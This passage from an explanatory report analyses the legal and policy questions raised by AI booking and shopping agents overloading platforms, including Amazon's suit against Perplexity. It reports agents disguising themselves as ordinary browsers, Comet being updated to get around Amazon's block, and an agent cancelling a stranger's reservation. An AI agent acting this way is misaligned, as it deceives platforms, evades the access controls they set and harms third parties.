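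An official interface can greatly reduce the number of requests per search. Suppose a booking website shows one evening per page and each page load sets off five requests. An agent checking 30 evenings would cause 150 requests on the website, but only eight through an interface like Yelp's. The platform also gets requests in a form it expects and can more easily recognise a repeated booking.

The agent's user also benefits, because changes to the website's layout don't affect an agent that uses the interface. But an interface may cover less than the website does. For instance, Yelp's partners have to send diners to a Yelp page if the restaurant requires a card. An agent that can't finish a booking through the interface may go back to clicking through the website, so a platform that wants agents to use the interface should make it cover every step of booking.

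### What identification can't fix

#### Agents that don't identify themselves

Platforms can verify signatures but can't force agents to sign their requests. An agent such as OpenClaw running on someone's laptop may have no provider to vouch for it, and its requests come from the same IP address as its owner's. Rijo notes that Cloudflare's paper is mainly about agents that run on a provider's computers and deals with local ones separately. The limits on identified agents also don't cap total agent traffic, since any unsigned agents count as people.

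Providers will sign requests to identify their agents only if it helps their users. Williams-Sonoma's terms require automated tools to identify themselves but also bar them unless the company has given written permission. An agent without permission is therefore turned away if it identifies itself but may get through if it doesn't. A booking platform can reverse this incentive by giving identified agents something useful, such as alerts about cancelled tables, and keeping stricter limits for visitors it can't identify. If those limits are too strict, they will also restrict people who browse without logging in.

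Even if a platform can identify agents, it still has to decide who should get a scarce table, so it would need a lottery or some other rule that ignores speed.

#### Small venues

A restaurant on Resy or OpenTable depends on the platform to check agents' signatures. One with its own booking form needs its web host or a network company such as Cloudflare to do it. Most owners will probably keep the default setting, so one company's choice of default could determine whether agents can reach thousands of restaurants. An owner who wants to admit agents on Tuesdays but not on Fridays needs a simple switch, preferably on the page where they manage their tables.

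Web signatures can't identify agents that phone. American phone companies already attach signatures to many calls to vouch for the caller's number, but these don't show whether an AI is speaking, so a host still has to ask, as Strauss did.

#### Who gets to choose

Once a platform can recognise every provider, it can also favour some of them. It might admit only those that pay, or give its own assistant the fastest access. Meta can negotiate with OpenTable, but a two-person start-up may not get an answer, and its agent would then work at some restaurants and not others. Companies can set such conditions in their terms of service. According to KQED, a US appeals court left that power intact in August in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

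Platforms need some discretion, because a provider that ignores its limits should lose access. Pattison and colleagues worry that platforms will use security as a pretext to push customers towards their own assistants. They propose making platforms disclose what they block and why. A booking platform could do this with a public page that lists its access requirements, request limits and any fees, and gives rejected providers a way to appeal. Restaurants should see this information too, since they lose bookings when a platform turns away an agent they would have accepted.

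## Legal responsibility and regulation

A platform can block an agent or suspend its user, but neither step compensates a restaurant for an evening of lost bookings. To recover its losses, the restaurant has to show somebody committed a legal wrong. Most computer law deals with people who break in or want to cause damage, so it applies poorly to accidental overload.

### Computer misuse statutes

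The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. It contains three offences of damaging a computer, graded by the offender's state of mind. It defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. A booking page that times out under too many requests isn't available, so an overload can count as damage even if the site recovers within an hour.

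In 2011 a federal appeals court applied this definition to a trade union that had bombarded the house builder Pulte Homes with thousands of phone calls and emails. The court held that messages can cause damage if they reduce a company's ability to use its systems, and it let Pulte's claim of intentional damage go ahead. It rejected a second claim, of unauthorised access, because anyone may phone or email a company.

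In Britain, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer. The person must know the act is unauthorised, and must either intend to impair the computer or hinder access to its programs or data, or be reckless about doing so. A series of acts counts as one act, and temporary impairment is enough, so repeated requests that slow a site for ten minutes could qualify.

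| State of mind | United States (CFAA) | Britain (section 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the damage | Up to 10 years in prison if the damage is unauthorised | Up to 10 years if the person knows the act is unauthorised |
| Reckless about it | Up to 5 years if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation | Same as for intention |
| Neither | Up to 1 year if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation and caused both damage and loss | No offence |

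These are the usual maximum terms for a first offence. The two longer American terms also require one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

American law covers some accidents that British law doesn't, but only if the access was unauthorised. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". By that reasoning, using an agent to search a public availability page without logging in is not an offence under this rule, even if the number of searches accidentally disrupts the service.

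#### A diner who wants a table

Suppose a diner asks an agent to watch for a table for two, and the agent checks the small booking site from the overload example every 18 seconds, using 0.3% of the site's capacity. The agent logs in with the diner's own account, and the diner neither wants to slow the site nor has any reason to expect that the agent will, so neither statute makes this a crime.

If the platform suspends the account and the diner has the agent open another, the access is probably unauthorised and the diner knows it. But one agent still causes almost no damage, so the diner may have broken the platform's rules without committing a computer crime.

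DPP v Lennon (2006), a British case about email, gives diners some further protection. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and argued that the company had authorised each one because a mail server exists to receive emails. The High Court disagreed, because consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages meant to disrupt the system. A diner's agent uses a booking site for its intended purpose, so its requests look authorised until the platform forbids them. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites the case in its discussion of denial-of-service attacks.

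#### A provider that knows the total

An agent's provider can count the requests that all its users' agents send to a site. Suppose its engineers see that the agents are sending a small booking site nine requests a second and that the site is responding more slowly. The site's owner then writes to the provider to say that the agents must stop. If the provider lets them continue, it knows that the requests are unauthorised, and it is probably reckless about slowing the site further.

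Under Section 3, causing an act counts as doing it, so the provider could commit the offence through its software. A provider based abroad could also be prosecuted, because the Crown Prosecution Service considers a target computer in England or Wales a sufficient link. The Service's list of factors that favour prosecution includes disguising one's identity, which is relevant to agents that pose as ordinary browsers.

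In the United States, too, a platform can withdraw authorisation by letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have agreed to it. But only whoever accessed the computer can commit the offences of reckless and accidental damage, and an AI agent's provider could argue that its users did the accessing. Who accessed the computer became the central question in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

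To sue over an overload under the CFAA, a platform would usually have to prove a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Loss includes the cost of responding and any revenue lost because of the interruption. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, 50 hours of investigation is enough, even without counting missed bookings. However, the CFAA rules out lawsuits over negligent software design, so a platform can't use it to sue a provider merely for forgetting to build in back-off.

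Neither statute helps much when agents take all the tables, because the booking page still works and correctly shows that somebody else has booked them. The statutes more closely fit the case of the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, because it changed another person's data.

### Trespass to a server

Trespass to chattels is an old civil wrong that covers interference with someone's movable property. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal judge in California applied it to web traffic. Bidder's Edge let shoppers compare auctions on many sites, and its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay said these queries accounted for up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.1% of the data it sent. Bidder's Edge said the figures were at most 1.11% and 0.7%.

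eBay had no evidence that its site had slowed down, but Judge Ronald Whyte still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop while the case continued. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, however small the share. He also thought that if he allowed it, other companies would send their own crawlers until eBay's system suffered. At the rate reported in the Resy suspension, 21 agents would match the traffic from Bidder's Edge.

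California's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, holding that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the recipient's computers or impairs their functioning, or threatens to do so. Intel's employees had spent time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the court did not regard lost working time as an injury to the computers.

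Under this standard, the number of agents matters. The first 90 agents on the small site raise its mean response time from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which is hard to call impairment. With 179 agents, a response takes 18 seconds. Each agent adds the same number of requests, so a platform would probably lose if it sued the first user to arrive and could seem to be singling someone out if it sued the last.

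The Hamidi court read the eBay decision as a case in which growing traffic threatened real harm, and it did not reject Whyte's concern about later crawlers. A platform that wants to stop a provider before the platform's site slows down would therefore need evidence that more agents are coming and that its spare capacity is nearly gone. Records of a year's growth in agent traffic could supply this evidence.

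A restaurant whose host spends half an hour talking to agents would have the same problem suing for trespass to chattels as Intel had in *Intel v. Hamidi*, because the phone still works and only staff time is lost. Its claim would be stronger if agents tied up its only line all evening, since nobody else could use it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The first major American lawsuit over a consumer agent concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose optional assistant can carry out tasks on websites. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was ordering goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts of its own. Perplexity agreed to stop. By August 2025, according to Kaba, Comet was logging in to customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser.

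PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon first put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, and Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

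In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

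The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals for using such a browser.

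The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had argued for this result in a brief to the court. EFF called the result legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. But the judges kept the ruling narrow, saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence, and noted that Amazon can still set terms for its users.

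Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon's latest step was an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers' activity contradicted. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its site, the August ruling loses its factual basis.

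#### Permission, not load

The case has been about permission throughout. In Kaba's letter, Amazon's costs come from tracing Comet, investigating it and building barriers against it. The complaint that Comet "degrades" shopping refers to missed offers and delivery options, with no mention of slow pages or overloaded servers. The ruling therefore sets no precedent on whether overloading a site is lawful.

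The reasoning may still affect a lawsuit over the load that agents place on a site. It protects providers whose agents run in the user's own browser, but Ropes & Gray warn that the result might be different for an agent that contacts a site from the provider's servers. Meta operates the virtual machine that Muse runs in, so Meta is more likely to count as the party that accessed the site. A provider could reduce this legal risk by moving its agent to users' laptops. Platforms would then find the agent harder to identify, and nobody could combine its requests with those of other users.

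Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks what the legal position of Perplexity's customers is if they, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon. He compares the case to one from 2007 in which Ticketmaster defeated the company RMG. Ticket brokers had used RMG's software to buy scarce seats, and under the new reasoning, perhaps only the brokers would have been liable. Holding users liable makes little sense for overload, since each diner causes a tiny part of it and can't see the rest.

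### Rules written for bots

#### New York's reservation law

Jackson asks whether New York's 2024 law against reservation bots makes AI booking apps illegal. The Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits a third-party reservation service from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. The law targets websites that resold tables at restaurants like Carbone, often after bots had booked them.

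The definition of such a service covers websites, apps and other internet services that offer or arrange restaurant reservations and belong to someone other than the restaurant. Instinct and Muse could both fit. But the law prohibits marketing and selling reservations, and an agent that books a table in its user's name at the user's request does neither.

The act therefore probably doesn't cover an agent that books for its own user. It could cover a provider that advertises tables at a named restaurant or charges a fee for each table it books. It might also cover Meta, which plans to take a cut of transactions, although an agreement with the restaurant or its booking platform could prevent that. The act doesn't limit how often a program may check for tables, so it wouldn't prevent an overload even if it applied.

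#### The BOTS Act

The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) makes it illegal to get around a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or purchasing order, or to sell tickets obtained this way. It covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. A dinner reservation isn't a ticket to such an event, and most restaurants are too small to be covered even when they sell tickets for a special evening.

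For concert tickets, the US BOTS Act's ban on bypassing a seller's controls applies even if the buyer doesn't plan to resell. An agent that opens five accounts to get past a four-ticket limit breaks the rule even if its user only wants to take nineteen friends. An agent doesn't break it by waiting in the virtual queue and then filling in the form faster than a person could, because it hasn't bypassed any control. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the act, and fans can't sue under it.

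Legislators could extend this approach to restaurants by prohibiting anyone from getting around a booking limit or a waiting room. This would protect a lottery from multiple entries, but it would not help a restaurant that has no such controls. If the law defined "getting around" vaguely, a diner could also break it by refreshing a page.

### The EU duty to disclose an AI caller

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, a provider must make sure that anyone who deals directly with its AI system is told that it is an AI. This includes a restaurant host who answers the system's call, even if the host isn't the provider's customer. The disclosure must be clear and come at the start, but it isn't required if it is already obvious that the system is an AI. Constantin reports that the duty also binds providers outside the EU and that fines can reach €15 million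 or 3% of worldwide turnover.

If Bouchon Racine were in Paris, under the rule Dave Strauss would not have had to ask whether a caller was a bot. A host who knows at once can end the call within seconds. In the earlier example of a single phone line, ending calls that quickly almost eliminated the effect on other callers.

The rule that an AI agent must disclose that it is an AI doesn't limit how many calls it makes or stop it from calling back. The agent doesn't have to say which company runs it or which diner it represents, so the host may not know where to complain. The contractors who placed calls during Meta's test were people and would have had nothing to disclose. An agent that uses a booking website usually interacts with a computer, so the rule doesn't cover searches and holds either. Any fine goes to the authorities, and the restaurant still bears its losses.

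### Who could pay

Suppose agents overload a booking platform for an hour on a Friday, and one restaurant loses ten parties that would each have spent £120. The restaurant loses £1,200 in sales but spends less on ingredients. It could try to recover its loss from the diners, the agent provider or the platform.

#### Contracts

Diners accept a booking platform's terms when they open their accounts. If the terms prohibit agents, the platform can sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone intended harm. But it has to show what the breach cost, which is difficult when a single diner's agent contributes only a fraction of the load, and suspending the account is cheaper than suing.

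If an agent books a table and the diner doesn't turn up, the restaurant can charge the no-show fee to the diner's card. Most American states have adopted a model law under which automated software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so blaming the agent is a weak defence. The diner can try to recover the fee from the agent's provider, but *AI Concierge Services*, a guide to contracts for booking software by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that consumer terms often limit liability to what the customer paid for the service. Under such a clause, a diner who pays $20 a month for the agent and is charged a $200 no-show fee might get back $20.

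The provider may have no contract with the platform. The popup that Amazon showed Muse users refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed", which doesn't mean that Meta agreed to them. A provider that uses an official booking interface, however, has signed an agreement. Morgan Lewis advises the companies to settle in advance who pays for duplicate bookings, unauthorised cancellations and losses to third parties. The companies could also add a clause on overload that sets a request limit and a price for exceeding it.

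Contract claims can succeed where claims under computer crime law fail. After hiQ's victory under the CFAA, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

The restaurant's contract is with the platform. If the restaurant pays £250 a month and the platform refunds the fee in proportion to the time lost, it gets about 35p for an hour's disruption. Platforms could offer more generous compensation, but they would have to charge higher fees to cover it. Diners who could not book usually have no claim, because nobody had promised them a table.

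#### Negligence

A restaurant that has no contract with the agent provider could sue the provider for negligence. The restaurant would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, that the provider failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss.

The duty of care is the hardest part of a negligence claim here because the restaurant has lost only money. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), contractors in England cut the power cable to a factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the other batches the factory could have made that day, because no physical damage had caused that loss. The restaurant's ten lost dinner parties resemble those other batches, since no physical damage caused their loss either.

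American courts usually take the same view, but some make exceptions. In People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail (1985), the airline lost flights and bookings when a chemical leak at a railway yard forced it to leave its Newark terminal for about twelve hours. New Jersey's Supreme Court let the airline sue, because the railway could foresee that an accident would hurt this particular business. A restaurant could argue that a provider whose agents constantly query one platform can foresee harm to the restaurants on it. The argument is stronger if the platform has already warned the provider.

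Whether the provider took reasonable care depends partly on what prevention would have cost. Suppose a shared check for all its users costs £10,000 a year, and polling separately for each user has a 5% chance each year of causing an outage that costs restaurants £500,000. The expected harm is £25,000 a year, so a careful provider would build the shared check. If the chance were 1%, the expected harm would be £5,000 a year, and the provider could reasonably keep polling separately. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a provider with neither back-off nor a request budget would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

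Causation is complicated when several providers contribute to an overload. Suppose three providers each have 60 agents polling the small site. Their requests and people's requests together use exactly its full capacity, and the site is overloaded. If any one provider had sent no requests, the mean response time would have been 0.3 seconds, so each provider's requests were necessary for the overload. Now suppose each provider has 100 agents. The site gets about 27 requests a second and can answer 20. If any one provider had sent no requests, the site would still have received 21 a second, so each can argue that it would have failed anyway.

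Courts don't always accept that excuse, and may hold a defendant liable for contributing substantially to the harm. They can also reduce the award if the victim failed to take simple precautions. A platform with no rate limit would probably recover less, and the provider could try to make the platform share the restaurant's losses.

A restaurant with £1,200 in lost sales is unlikely to sue. The platform is more likely to, because it has the logs, a larger loss and perhaps a contract with the provider.

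### Proposals for new rules

#### Making providers responsible for total load

One proposal would make a provider legally responsible for the combined load its agents place on any one service. The provider can pool its users' availability checks and slow them all down, whereas each user sees only their own task. Under such a rule, the provider could no longer defend itself by arguing that each user's requests were reasonable.

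Automatic liability for every overload would go too far. A provider doesn't know how many requests a site can handle or how many people are using it. If the provider always paid, a platform would have less reason to fix a slow query or buy another server. The rule would also depart from the CFAA, which protects software makers from claims of negligent design.

It could also favour large companies. If a gateway that tracks requests to every site costs £50,000 a year, a provider with a million users pays 5p per user, while one with a thousand pays £50. If small providers were exempt, twenty of them with nine agents each could still use up the small site's spare capacity. Open-source agents that people run on their own laptops may have no provider to hold responsible.

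A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. The law could require providers to obey refusals and published request limits, and hold them liable for damage if they don't. Providers wouldn't have to guess a platform's capacity, and even a two-person company could implement standard back-off code. The platform would have to set a limit before it could claim damages. It would still need to handle bursts in which every agent sends only one request, because a refusal comes only after the request has arrived.

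#### Requiring agents to identify themselves

Amazon asked Perplexity to identify Comet's assistant in its requests, and Perplexity declined. A legal requirement for agents to identify themselves would settle such disputes and let platforms set separate limits for agents. It would also remove the advantage that disguised agents now have over identified ones.

The main objection to requiring AI agents to identify themselves is that a platform could use the label to shut out competitors. Amazon has already blocked Muse, and an identification rule without a right of access would make such blocks easier to enforce. A start-up that spent two hours registering with each of 200 platforms would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and might still be refused. A central register would reduce the work, but whoever ran it would gain power over which agents can operate.

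The rule would also need a careful definition of an agent. Screen readers and password managers act on web pages for their users, and a blind diner shouldn't lose access because a law treats assistive software as a bot. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate platforms, sometimes without the platforms' approval. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, summarised in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and two civil liberties groups warn that Amazon's reading of computer crime law would discourage such work. A broad identification duty could also discourage it.

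The requirement makes most sense for agents that run on a commercial provider's servers and hold slots or make bookings, because they can use up scarce tables and there is a company to enforce the rule against. It should come with limits on when platforms can refuse agents, like those that Pattison and colleagues propose. Otherwise, a rule meant to stop disguised traffic could leave diners unable to use any assistant except the platform's own.

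#### Reporting harm to outside services

AI incident reports could include harm to businesses that neither use nor sell the system involved. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, breaches of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. An hour-long disruption to restaurant bookings wouldn't normally qualify. A lower threshold for AI agents would give researchers better evidence than complaints in newspapers.

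An AI provider can't tell from its logs whether other customers lost service, and the booking platform may not know whose agents took part. To give a full account of an incident, each would have to report what it knows, and a third party would have to match the reports. Regulators would have to keep some details confidential, because the reports would also reveal how much traffic it takes to bring a site down, which would help attackers.

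A low reporting threshold would produce more reports than anyone could read. If a provider's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in a thousand is refused, a rule that counted every refusal would require 1,000 reports daily. Large companies could automate them, but a small developer would have to choose between filing reports and fixing the fault. A narrower rule could apply only when a platform notifies the provider of an outage that lasted at least ten minutes and the provider finds its own agents in the traffic. This would miss unnoticed harm and most phone calls, and platforms might stay silent to protect their reputations. But it would require little work in months without outages, and a few dozen such reports would show how often agents had taken part in an outage and what they were trying to book.
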